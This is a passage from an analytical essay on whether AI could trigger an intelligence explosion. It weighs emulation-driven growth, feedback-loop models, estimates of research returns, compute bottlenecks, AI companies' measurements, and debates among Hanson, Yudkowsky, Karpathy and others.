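Hanson has argued since the 1990s that copying alone would make the economy grow extremely fast, even if no emulation were cleverer than the person it came from. Normally, investment can increase the number of machines and buildings much faster than the number of workers. If capital has an exponent of one-third in the production function, doubling it with the same workforce raises output by only 26 percent. Once investors can buy emulated workers too, they can double output by doubling both capital and labour, so a shortage of labour no longer limits growth.

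Suppose an emulated worker, together with its computer, tools and share of a building, costs $200,000 and produces $100,000 worth of goods a year. If the owners reinvest half of the output and nothing wears out, the economy grows by 25 percent a year and doubles in just under three years. If the worker and its equipment cost only $20,000, the economy doubles in a little over three months. In Hanson's 1998 model, growth rates rose at least tenfold, and in his book *The Age of Em* (2016) he guessed that an economy of emulations might double about every month. Wages would fall towards the cost of running the hardware, because anyone who needed another worker could make one.

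This growth is very fast but only exponential, since nothing in the example makes the workers or their technology better. Energy, raw materials and building time could also limit it, as other hard-to-improve inputs do in the model of Aghion and colleagues. But if some of the copies did research, the equation for machine researchers would apply to them, and growth could become faster than exponential.

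Whole-brain emulation is a long way off. In October 2024 the FlyWire project published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, with more than 500 million connections. Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain in this detail, let alone a human one, which has about 86 billion neurons. Images of a cubic millimetre of human brain from a 2024 study took up 1.4 petabytes, and a whole brain is about a million times as large.

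Software traces most of a brain's wiring, but people have to correct its mistakes. Correcting them took roughly 33 person-years for the fly brain. At the same rate per neuron, a human brain would take about 20 million person-years, so mapping one isn't feasible without much better AI to do the tracing. This makes emulation less likely to arrive before AI that can do research.

Emulating a brain also requires more than a map of its wiring. In 1986, biologists published the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons, but simulations still reproduce only parts of its behaviour. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but gives only indirect clues to how strongly they affect each other, how chemicals in the brain change their activity, and how the connections change with learning. An emulation that got these wrong might be unable to think even if it had all the right neurons.

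### How far to widen the narrow claim

Philosophers differ on which kinds of intelligent systems to include. David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, considers only artificial agents. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, defines the explosion as a process in which "each generation of intelligent systems creates more intelligent systems in turn", which could include people. His original paper counted emulations as AI, and people with sufficiently powerful brain implants as artificial systems. Under those definitions, the narrow claim covers every route discussed here except better tools and purely biological enhancement.

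An account of the singularity does not need to include Engelbart's tools, because they left the researchers' own abilities much as they were. Biological enhancement does belong in such an account in principle, but it would be too slow for what people would call an explosion. If each generation gained 10 percent and generations were 25 years apart, Chalmers's hundredfold increase would take more than 1,200 years. Ord's result on generation times also rules out singular growth through biological enhancement, because children cannot grow up arbitrarily fast.

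With embryo selection, implants, emulation and AI, the thing being improved is the researcher, and a better researcher can work on making better researchers. A better chip or gene sequencer still needs someone to design its successor. The narrow claim is therefore about minds, of which AI is one kind.

The routes differ mainly in how quickly and easily people can change and copy the resulting mind. An enhanced child takes decades to train, cannot be duplicated, and may not choose to work in research. An implant requires surgery on every user. An emulation would be as easy to copy as any other program, but hard to improve, because its makers would have copied a design they did not understand. Developers can copy an AI system just as easily, and although they understand little of what goes on inside it, they already have methods for training a better one.

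## AI systems that do AI research

AI developers already use each generation of models to help build the next, mainly by having them write code and run experiments. According to the narrow claim, progress will accelerate rapidly once models can do this work without people. That depends on whether each improvement adds more research capacity than the next one requires, and on whether the models would have enough computing power for their experiments.

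### Three loops and their delays

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, training data and other techniques used to build the next model. In the chip-design loop, AI does the chip research now done by companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, and developers use the better chips to train better AI. In the chip-production loop, robots mine the materials and build and run the factories.

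| Loop | Delay in each turn | Odds that it accelerates by itself | Possible gain before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months, to train a new model | About 50 percent | 10^13 |
| Chip design | Many months, to make enough new chips | About 65 percent | A further 10^6 |
| Chip production | Years, to build factories | About 80 percent | A further 10^5, or 10^14 with all the sun's energy |

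Davidson and colleagues put the odds at about 75 percent for the first two loops together and 90 percent for all three. These figures are their own judgements, and they assume that AI already does all the work in the loop and that no regulation or similar obstacle interferes. The gains are in effective computing, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software.

The slowest feedback loop, robot production, is the most likely to accelerate. If robots can build everything needed to make more robots, doubling the number of robots doubles the rate of production, so growth is exponential, as it is with Hanson's emulated workers. Any improvement in the robots would then make growth faster than exponential, unless raw materials became too hard to extract. Software doesn't start with exponential growth in this way, because developers can't discover the same idea twice.

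The software loop could produce the most sudden explosion, because training a model takes only about three months and fine-tuning takes much less. Chip factories can start making a new design within weeks, but Nvidia's AI chip sales have recently doubled about once a year. At that pace, making as many new chips as already exist would take about a year.

Davidson and colleagues also expect AI to take over the software work first, because it is entirely virtual and AI companies can train models on records of their own work. Chip research relies on physical experiments and on specialised skills that engineers outside those companies pass on from master to apprentice.

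AI has made small contributions to software for years. Ord mentions systems that found better methods for training neural networks in 2016 and a faster way to multiply matrices in 2022. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system whose discoveries cut a language model's training time by 1 percent. By a common estimate, software efficiency triples every year, so 1 percent equals about three days of ordinary progress. AlphaEvolve also simplified a circuit in Google's AI chips, a small contribution to the second loop.

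Gains of this kind can run out quickly. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses the term "growth spurts" for the temporary accelerations that would result if AI improved only some parts of AI development.

### What a doubling of research buys

According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, about 700-fold by 2026. Efficiency doubled more than nine times, but research effort was also growing quickly.

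In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated how many times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. They divided the growth rate of efficiency in several areas of AI by the growth rate of research inputs, and got values between 1 and 4.

This is the ratio λ/β from Jones's model, which came to about 5 for chips. If AI does all the research, growth runs away when the ratio is above 1. (Many papers call this ratio r. It is different from the growth exponent r, which is 1+λ−β, but one is above 1 exactly when the other is.)

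In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) compares his own estimate with earlier work. That work includes a study of computer chess by Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024), an estimate by Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025), and two estimates in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* by Ho and Whitfill (2025).

| Source | Evidence | Central estimate of λ/β | Range |
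|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of AI | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

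Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values on both sides of it. Whether the ratio is slightly above or below this threshold would make only a moderate difference at first. If λ is 0.6 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months, ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, take 3.7 years with a ratio of 1.2 and 7.6 years with a ratio of 0.83.

The data behind the estimates are poor. For their language model estimate, Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of published papers on language processing, which leaves out work borrowed from other fields. For example, language models use "residual connections", which owe much to computer vision research. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average growth rate for efficiency, so they had to assume steady progress, although the arrival of reasoning models may have sped it up.

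They tried a second method, based on OpenAI's staff and its spending on computing since late 2022. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and spending on computing 3.7-fold. They gave computing two-thirds of the weight, which meant that total research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Efficiency tripled each year. These figures imply a ratio of about 0.96, half the ratio they got from counting papers.

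Estimates of efficiency growth also vary widely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists values from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year when all kinds of software improvement are included. If research effort triples every year, the ratio is 0.4 at the low end and 2.1 at the high end. The choice of efficiency estimate alone can therefore determine whether the model predicts a runaway.

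### Better researchers or more of them

The ratio treats a large enough number of weak researchers as equal to one excellent researcher. Tadepalli finds this implausible. For example, he doubts that any number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

His model therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much AI gets done on those tasks per unit of computing. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the overall pace of research. Improving capability alone spreads the same chips over more tasks without increasing the total amount of AI labour. A runaway requires both to improve fast enough.

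The condition for efficiency is again that the ratio exceeds 1. The condition for capability is that the share of work only people can do shrinks quickly enough as the technology improves. Unlike in the model of Aghion and colleagues, AI never has to do every task, because automation itself speeds up.

Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizons. He assumes that research work is distributed across task lengths in the same way as the longer tasks in METR's set. Under that assumption, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the work still done by people, and capability progress scores 3.45, above the required 1. In simulations that varied all the inputs, both conditions held 49 percent of the time, and efficiency was the weaker of the two 80 percent of the time. He warns that the 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges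 he chose to span the published evidence.

The capability score is probably too optimistic because it is based on the assumption that longer tasks are harder for AI. An experienced scientist may need only ten minutes to decide which line of research to abandon, but a model that can write software for days may still be unable to make that decision.

The efficiency score may also be too high, because Tadepalli measures past research effort by headcount alone. The score falls from 1.07 to 0.8 with Ho and Whitfill's figure for OpenAI, which includes computing.

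### More researchers on the same chips

Tadepalli's model covers the computing power that runs AI researchers but leaves out the computing power they need for experiments. That need could be the main obstacle to a runaway driven by software alone. AI researchers test most ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power, so a million extra researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that final training runs used only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024, and that experiments used most of the rest.

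The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing. If it is above 1, good researchers can make up for a shortage of computing, for instance by designing better experiments or learning more from small ones, and the threshold for λ/β stays at 1. If it is below 1, computing eventually limits research however many AI researchers there are. A runaway would then be possible only if ideas got easier to find as software improved, in which case a constant number of human researchers could also cause one. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

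One study estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If the two are good substitutes, companies should have responded by buying far more computing per researcher, and they did. The estimated elasticity was 2.58, which means that a doubling of wages relative to the price of computing was associated with about six times as much computing per researcher.

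Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption, so that research depended on the number of experiments close to the size of the best current model rather than on the raw amount of computing. Models were getting bigger, so each such experiment needed more computing every year. On this assumption, research became more expensive even as chips got cheaper, and the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

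Neither estimate is a good reason to be confident about the bottleneck. The same data support both sides of the dispute, and there are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always one-third of training computing. This assumption especially undermines the second estimate, because it makes the number of large experiments nearly constant. But if the first estimate were right, accounting for the size of the models should not have changed the result, and it changed the result completely.

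Ho and Whitfill consider an elasticity of exactly 1, where a lack of computing slows research but never stops it. The test is then whether λ/β times researchers' share of research spending exceeds 1. They estimate that share at about one-third, which lowers the central estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63. Their other central estimates also fall below 1.

An elasticity below 1 rules out a runaway but allows a burst of progress. Suppose computing accounts for two-thirds of research spending and the number of chips stays fixed. With an elasticity of 0.5, an unlimited supply of AI researchers would raise research effort by at most 50 percent. The limit is about 5 times the original effort at 0.8 and 38 times at 0.9. Although an elasticity of 0.9 still rules out a runaway in theory, a year of research at 38 times the normal effort might be hard to distinguish from a singularity.

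People who expect an explosion reply that AI might get better at using small experiments to predict what will work in large models. If researchers can learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of the size, the same chips can test a thousand times as many ideas. Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed advantage of this kind does not change the threshold. To change it, the advantage would have to keep growing as AI improved, and nobody knows whether it would.

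Past improvements in software may have depended on growing computing power in another way. The appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports evidence that many algorithms improve large models more than small ones. Developers found these algorithms while the computing power used for training was growing four- to fivefold a year. If AI systems found many more of them using a fixed stock of chips, some would bring little benefit until there was enough computing power for larger training runs.

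In practice, the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, partly because AI brings in revenue and investment. This market loop is weaker and slower than a software loop, but it could keep the software loop going. Davidson and colleagues therefore think that an explosion could still happen if software alone proved too weak, but that it would take months or years longer because more chips would have to be made first.

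Ho and Whitfill argue that more statistical analysis of old data will not resolve the dispute, but that experiments might. An AI company could randomly assign similar teams different computing budgets and compare how much they achieve. They also suggest testing how often an algorithm that works in a small model still works in a large one, although only a few companies can afford to run that test at full size.

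### Thorstad and Felten on diminishing returns

David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* challenges the assumption that growth would accelerate at all. He argues that such an unusual claim needs strong evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect the opposite: good ideas get harder to find, one part that cannot improve can slow the rest, and physical limits eventually stop any growth. He adds that exponential increases in resources such as computing power have often brought only linear gains in performance.

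The models already include most of these objections, as β, an elasticity below 1, or a ceiling. Ideas becoming harder to find slows the loop but need not stop it, as the research figures for chips showed. A ceiling matters only if it is near. Davidson and colleagues believe that software could become about ten trillion times as efficient, but nobody has come close to testing an improvement that large.

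Thorstad is right about the burden of proof. Estimates that fall on both sides of the threshold are not the strong evidence he asks for, but they also give little support to the view that the loop must die out.

His last objection is the hardest to answer. The computer scientist Edward Felten had already made a version of it in January 2018 on the blog of CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University. Computer chess ratings rose in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, while both computing power and the performance of the algorithms grew exponentially. If designing machines is like chess, a machine a thousand times as powerful might be only a few steps better at designing its successor. Felten assumes that intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, so after time T it is roughly proportional to T log T, which is only slightly faster than linear growth.

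The conclusion depends on whether the logarithm determines absolute gains or the percentage growth rate. In Felten's equation, it determines how much a machine adds in absolute terms. But the algorithms and chips behind chess programs improved by a percentage each year, so their absolute gains kept getting larger. If the logarithm determines the percentage growth rate instead, growth is double exponential, as in Ord's example. Felten's argument still matters even then, because the acceleration disappears if ideas get even slightly harder to find.

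Felten also considers only a single machine that becomes more intelligent. Doubling the efficiency of software can make one machine slightly better at research, but it can also allow twice as many machines to run. The estimates of λ/β rely on the second effect, so diminishing returns to intelligence do not undermine them. But the extra machines need computing power for their experiments, so the bottleneck is still a concern.

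### What the AI companies have measured

Most measurements of AI's contribution to AI research come from the companies that sell the models, and these companies measure different things. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its model Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic divided the work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings and has not published the list of categories or the individual scores, so outsiders cannot check the results.

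Anthropic also reported in September that it had found no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI. The two findings are compatible because, by Amdahl's law, if AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest went no faster, overall progress would be only 1.35 times as fast. The true speed-up could be larger because Claude also helps with work it does not lead, but the share of work that AI leads can rise a long way before progress doubles.

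*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* collects several other measurements:

| Who measured | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lines of code merged per engineer per day, 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | Up about 8-fold |
| Anthropic | Staff members' own estimates of their productivity gain from Claude, 2026 | About 4-fold |
| METR | Technical workers' own estimates of their gain from AI, 2026 | 1.4- to 2-fold |
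| Anthropic | How often Claude made better research decisions than people | 64 percent in April 2026, against 50 percent for models from 2025 |
| OpenAI | Share of research computing used to run coding models within the company | Up 100-fold in six months, to July 2026 |

These figures all suggest that people are using AI more or benefiting more from it, but none directly measures how fast AI is improving. An engineer can merge eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries. People are also poor judges of their own productivity. When METR tested experienced programmers in 2025, AI tools slowed them down, but the programmers believed they had worked faster. The rise in OpenAI's computing share shows that the company considers coding models a good use of its chips, but computing is an input, and a company that uses a hundred times as much of it should expect more output.

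OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern", its term for a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that more than half of the system's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human intervention. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam argues that OpenAI's results on real research tasks are flat. If he is right, higher scores on other tests have not led to better performance on the research that AI would need to do to improve itself.

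In published benchmarks, models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but they often fail at complicated debugging. Optimisation is easy to automate because a computer can check the answer. Progress might therefore accelerate in optimisation, programming and mathematics but stay slow in work where success is harder to judge, including some of the research that leads to better AI.

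### Whether the loop can sustain itself yet

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, tries to compare the reported productivity gains with the threshold. It measures AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Like Felten's chess ratings, the index rises by a roughly constant amount each time computing power doubles, in this case about 4.5 points.

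They assume that doubling software efficiency raises the index by the same 4.5 points, and that doubling efficiency requires doubling research effort (λ/β = 1). The loop therefore sustains itself only if a 4.5-point gain doubles research effort, which is about 15 percent more effort per point, compounded continuously.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Cunningham and his co-authors assume that AI brought no overall productivity gain at the time of the earlier model, and they use Anthropic's fourfold figure for the later one. These figures imply a gain of about 9 percent per point. A self-sustaining loop would have required about a twelvefold gain over the same 16 points. They conclude that the loop is probably too weak to sustain itself at present, although it seems to be getting stronger.

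They think the fourfold figure is probably too high. METR's survey results imply a gain of only 2 to 4 percent per point. The fourfold figure also applies only to people's work, and research needs computing as well. If staff account for a third of research spending and computing for the rest, making staff four times as productive raises total effort only 1.6-fold.

Other uncertainties could reverse the conclusion. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, λ/β is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to 7 percent per point, below the 9 percent figure. The 9 percent is also an average over more than a year in which the models improved a great deal. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last four, the recent gain would be 17 percent per point, enough to pass even the original threshold.

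AI has taken on a growing share of AI research in 2026, but nobody has shown that this makes the feedback loop strong enough to accelerate without more people or chips. When METR surveyed forecasters in August 2025, most expected no such acceleration soon. The median expert gave a 20 percent chance that the growth of effective computing would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 percent. Those forecasts came before most of the measurements described here.

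AI companies could remove much of the uncertainty about whether a runaway occurs by publishing how much computing power they used to train their recent models and how they divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and AI labour. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would by itself remove 45 percent of that uncertainty, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

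## Whether AI continues earlier acceleration or breaks with it

People who agree that AI will help to build better AI still disagree about how new that would be. Some see AI as the latest in a long line of inventions that made inventing easier, and expect the old pattern of growth to continue. Others expect a break, because AI could replace the human minds that have done the inventing so far. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in 2008 on a blog they shared, and their posts later appeared as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). ("Foom" is slang for a very sudden takeoff.)

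### One machine or many inventors

Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would have an almost unprecedented impact and would probably arrive within a century. Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local increase in capability", meaning that a single AI would become far more capable than anything else within weeks or hours. Most critics objected to the speed, but Hanson objected to the claim that the increase would be local. He put the chance of one hand-coded AI suddenly going from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1 percent, and thought Yudkowsky put it at over 10 percent.

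Hanson began with tools that help people improve other tools. If tool A helps with B, B with C, and C with A, all three may improve quickly for a while. He considered such cycles an ordinary part of growth and thought they usually run out soon. By his count, at most three such cycles in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

His case against a sudden takeover has three premises. A good tool depends on thousands of small insights from the large community that makes and uses it. A mind is equally complicated, so it too improves mainly through many small changes. And competitors learn from each other, because they share standards and suppliers and copy what works. He concluded that no team, human or artificial, is likely to get far ahead of the rest of the world by improving its own tools in private.

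In a 2010 post, Hanson compared a mind to a city. In principle, someone with a deep theory of cities could design a better one, persuade everyone to move there, and spend the profits on an even better design. Hanson argued that nobody worries about such a runaway city because cities work well only when people get countless details right. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he adds that, judging by how often papers are cited, progress does not come in large lumps in any academic field.

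The strongest evidence against Hanson would be a single project using a few new ideas to get so far ahead that well-funded rivals could not catch up. *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk* quotes his later observation that leading machine-learning systems are close in ability and improve gradually. That supports him, although a company could build a lead with models it has not released.

AI's development after 2008 does not clearly favour either Hanson or Yudkowsky. Hanson admired Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense facts by hand, and suspected that researchers overrated clever designs compared with knowledge. Yudkowsky thought Cyc was hopeless. Today's language models depend on an enormous amount of human knowledge, but they absorb it by training on text with a fairly general learning method. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later attempt to score the debate,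 thought Hanson was right about human knowledge and advised waiting before judging most of the rest.

Hanson's argument is also consistent with much of the narrow claim. If AI did all the AI research at ten competing companies that copied each other, runaway progress could still occur, but it would be spread across the companies rather than confined to one machine.

### An explosion at 2 percent a year

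Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving cars, sees more continuity between AI and earlier technology. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "we're in an intelligence explosion already and have been for decades". He regards language models as a continuation of compilers, search engines and code editors, which helped engineers build the next generation of tools.

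Karpathy looked for the effect of computers and smartphones in statistics on gross domestic product and could not find it. People adopted them so gradually that total output kept growing at the same exponential rate. He reasons that AI is a new kind of program that people will also adopt gradually, so growth will remain near 2 percent a year.

His years at Tesla explain some of his confidence that adoption will be slow. A truck drove itself in a demonstration in 1986, and around 2014 he took a flawless ride in an early self-driving car from the company now called Waymo. More than a decade later, self-driving cars were still rare. He describes the work as a "march of nines", in which going from 90 to 99 percent reliability takes as much effort as going from 99 to 99.9 percent.

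Patel objected that AI able to do a person's whole job would be labour itself, rather than a tool that raises productivity. Billions of artificial workers could start companies and invent things, as billions of skilled immigrants could. He noted that growth had risen before, from about 0.2 to 2 percent a year in the Industrial Revolution, and that Hong Kong and Shenzhen had grown by more than 10 percent a year for decades. The Asian cities are a weak precedent for the whole world because they could copy methods that richer places had already worked out, so the Industrial Revolution is a better one.

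Karpathy replied that computers have been doing labour for a long time, and that Patel was assuming a sudden jump that had no precedent. Patel answered that the Industrial Revolution was such a jump. Karpathy doubted the records from before it. His doubt is reasonable, but poor records alone can't explain so large a rise in growth. Patel added that nobody looking closely at 1770 or 1870 would have found one crucial invention behind the jump, yet the economy's growth rate had risen tenfold.

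Karpathy's forecast that growth will stay at 2 percent also conflicts with his answer to another question. When Patel asked whether AI would be continuous with the "hyper-exponential trend" of history, Karpathy said yes, but on such a trend the growth rate keeps rising. The blog post *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* makes a similar complaint. An economy growing at 2 percent a year doubles in 35 years, compared with less than four at Patel's 20 percent.

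That computers did not visibly raise GDP growth is also weaker evidence than it seems. If ideas get harder to find, an economy needs better and better tools just to keep growing at the same rate. Growth might have fallen to 1 percent without computers, and we can't tell from the GDP curve whether it would have.

Karpathy's forecast would be wrong if rich countries, which can't grow by catching up with richer ones, grew by 5 percent or more a year for a decade. Patel's would be wrong if companies could cheaply hire AI to do almost any job but growth stayed near 2 percent for decades.

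### Evolution as the longest trend

*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (Erden, 2025) argues that AI continues an acceleration that began with the origin of life. The paper observes that evolution builds new capabilities by reusing processes that already work, and that inventors do the same when they combine old inventions into new ones. Each gain leaves more to build with, so capability rises faster and faster. On this view, the singularity is the next stage of that acceleration, when major breakthroughs follow each other within very short times.

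The history of life is less smooth than this suggests. Karpathy, drawing on the biochemist Nick Lane, points out that bacteria and similar microbes spent about two billion years evolving very diverse chemistry without producing anything like an animal. A process that stalls for that long seems to depend on a few rare steps, and its average speed is little help in predicting when the next one will come.

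Erden also denies that present AI can drive a singularity. A neural network trained on a new task tends to lose what it learned from earlier ones, so it cannot keep building on its own discoveries. Erden wants a new design that learns continually, reuses what it has learned, and plans. Erden therefore predicts that the overall curve will continue, but thinks this requires a break from how AI works now.

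Erden's diagnosis would be wrong if AI built with today's methods greatly sped up research. Developers can already partly avoid the problem by training each new model on old and new data together. Erden thinks this becomes impractical for a machine that has to learn continually in the real world, because the store of old data keeps growing. But a company that trains a new model every few months can pass on discoveries this way, though with a delay in each turn of the loop.

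### The part that stayed the same

Yudkowsky saw breaks in the same history. For billions of years, stars formed and burned out without passing on what had made some of them last. Then a molecule began to copy itself with occasional errors, and the better copies spread. Nobody could have predicted squirrels by extrapolating from stars. He thought an AI able to redesign its own thinking would be about as large a break.

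Good had made the basic argument that a machine able to design machines could design a better designer. Yudkowsky added an explanation of why earlier inventions had not started the same process. People invented farming, writing and science, and each helped them to invent more. But like Engelbart's tools, these inventions left the inventors' brains almost unchanged, and people could not redesign them.

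He gave the example of asking an AI to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. A human programmer who wrote one would not have a better memory afterwards. But if the AI uses the old algorithm itself, it can install the new one and be better at its next job, which may be another improvement to itself.

Yudkowsky started from the premises that invention depends mostly on thinking, that the machinery of thought has so far been constant, and that AI could improve that machinery. He concluded that past growth is a poor guide to what would follow. He also made the bold prediction, summarised in *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, that a process good at improving other things should either stall or accelerate explosively when someone turns it on itself, and is very unlikely to progress at a human pace.

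The weakest point is the claim that the brain matters far more than everything people have added to it. People think with notes, books, colleagues and computers, all of which have improved. Patel cites the AI researcher Quintin Pope, who argues that humans had roughly their present brains 60,000 years ago but needed about 50,000 years to accumulate enough culture for farming. On this account, most of the later acceleration came from shared knowledge. Language models get that knowledge at the start of their training, so Pope does not expect AI to repeat the sharp human takeoff.

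Pope's argument shows that growth can speed up enormously without a better brain, but not what a better brain would add, because nobody has seen one. On that question, Yudkowsky compares humans with chimpanzees, which cannot do science no matter how much human culture they are exposed to.

Yudkowsky's prediction that self-improvement would either fizzle or explode is also too strong. He compared it to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron releases 0.9994 others on average and grows if each releases 1.0006. But a reaction just above the threshold can grow slowly. If each improvement to an AI led to 1.0006 more of the same size, and each round took three months, the rate of improvement would take about 290 years to double. At 1.1 it would take almost two years, and at 1.19 it would take one. A fairly wide range of values would therefore give a pace people could follow. Yudkowsky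 could reply that the AI would not stay in that range, because the improvements would keep raising the number.

The evidence would count against him and Good if an AI did practically all AI research, at least as well as the best people, for several generations of models without any increase in the pace. Today's systems cannot provide this test because people still do essential parts of the work.

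Hanson's most general objection was to Yudkowsky's method. He said that every comparison leaves something out, and that which features matter depends on the purpose. For example, a hammer's weight matters to someone carrying it, but its colour matters to someone hanging it on a wall as decoration. He preferred ideas from growth economics because economists had tried them on many past events, whereas Yudkowsky relied on concepts he had largely worked out himself.

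Hanson's ideas draw on a record of earlier accelerations, but people did the thinking in all of them. Yudkowsky's ideas concern what happens when people no longer do the thinking, which has no precedent. A person's view of the dispute seems to depend mostly on which problem they think is more serious, that Hanson's cases may not resemble AI or that Yudkowsky has no cases.

### Declarations that the singularity has begun

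Since 2025 several people in the technology industry have said that the singularity is here or close. In his essay *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Sam Altman claimed that humanity was past the "event horizon" and that the takeoff had begun. Writers on the singularity usually use "event horizon" for a future that nobody can foresee. Altman almost certainly did not mean this, because he went on to forecast what AI would do over the next few years.

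Altman's essay draws on both claims. He described how AI helps people do AI research and called this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", which is an early form of the narrow claim. He also described progress as one smooth curve that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, which is close to Kurzweil's view. In July 2026 he said that the singularity is happening now and that it is part of "one crazy exponential". These statements are inconsistent if taken literally, because an exponential curve has no special point.

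Elon Musk, whose company builds AI, said in July 2026 that the singularity had arrived. In August, Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, said that the world "had entered the singularity" as of January 1st. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that it had begun in 2026. All four treat the singularity as Kurzweil does, as a period that people can live in but in which change is too rapid for them to keep up with.

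Their reasons are harder to identify. Clark's company publishes figures on how much AI research its own models lead, so his version probably rests on the narrow claim. The Collisons gave a date but didn't say what happened on it, and Musk's statement is compatible with either claim. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious, saying that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity", which seems to place the main event in the future.

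None of these statements requires infinite growth, and none reports a machine that surpasses people at everything, which Vinge considered the essence of the singularity. People can apply the word more easily now because they have dropped its most demanding meanings. Most of the speakers also run or co-founded companies that sell AI. Their declarations are good evidence of how people now use the word, but poor evidence that runaway progress has begun.

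### Benchmarks, output and adoption

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives some support to the view that the pace of AI progress changed. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, from Epoch AI, the research organisation that publishes the index, found that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before. Epoch's data up to September 2026 show roughly the same pace, 14 points a year since September 2024.

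At 4.5 points per doubling of training computing, a gain of 15 points a year corresponds to roughly a tenfold annual increase in computing, and the earlier pace of about 8 points to a little over threefold. The acceleration is substantial, but it looks like a single change of slope between two straight lines. A strong feedback loop should have kept the line curving upwards.

The timing is also evidence against the loop as the cause. The pace rose in 2024, around when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. AI still led only a negligible share of research at Anthropic in February 2026, and that share rose steeply by August with no clear change in the index. New research takes months to reach a finished model, so an effect could still appear later.

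The steady pace is also consistent with AI having contributed. AI companies greatly increased their spending on research over this period. As with chips, progress may have stayed steady because growing effort just kept up with growing difficulty, and AI may already be supplying part of that effort.

The wider economy looks much as Karpathy predicted. US output grew by 2 to 3 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, and output per hour grew at a similar rate. Productivity grew faster than in the 2010s but no faster than in the boom around 2000. Some of the growth in output came from building data centres, which reflects companies' expectations of AI more than any gains from using it.

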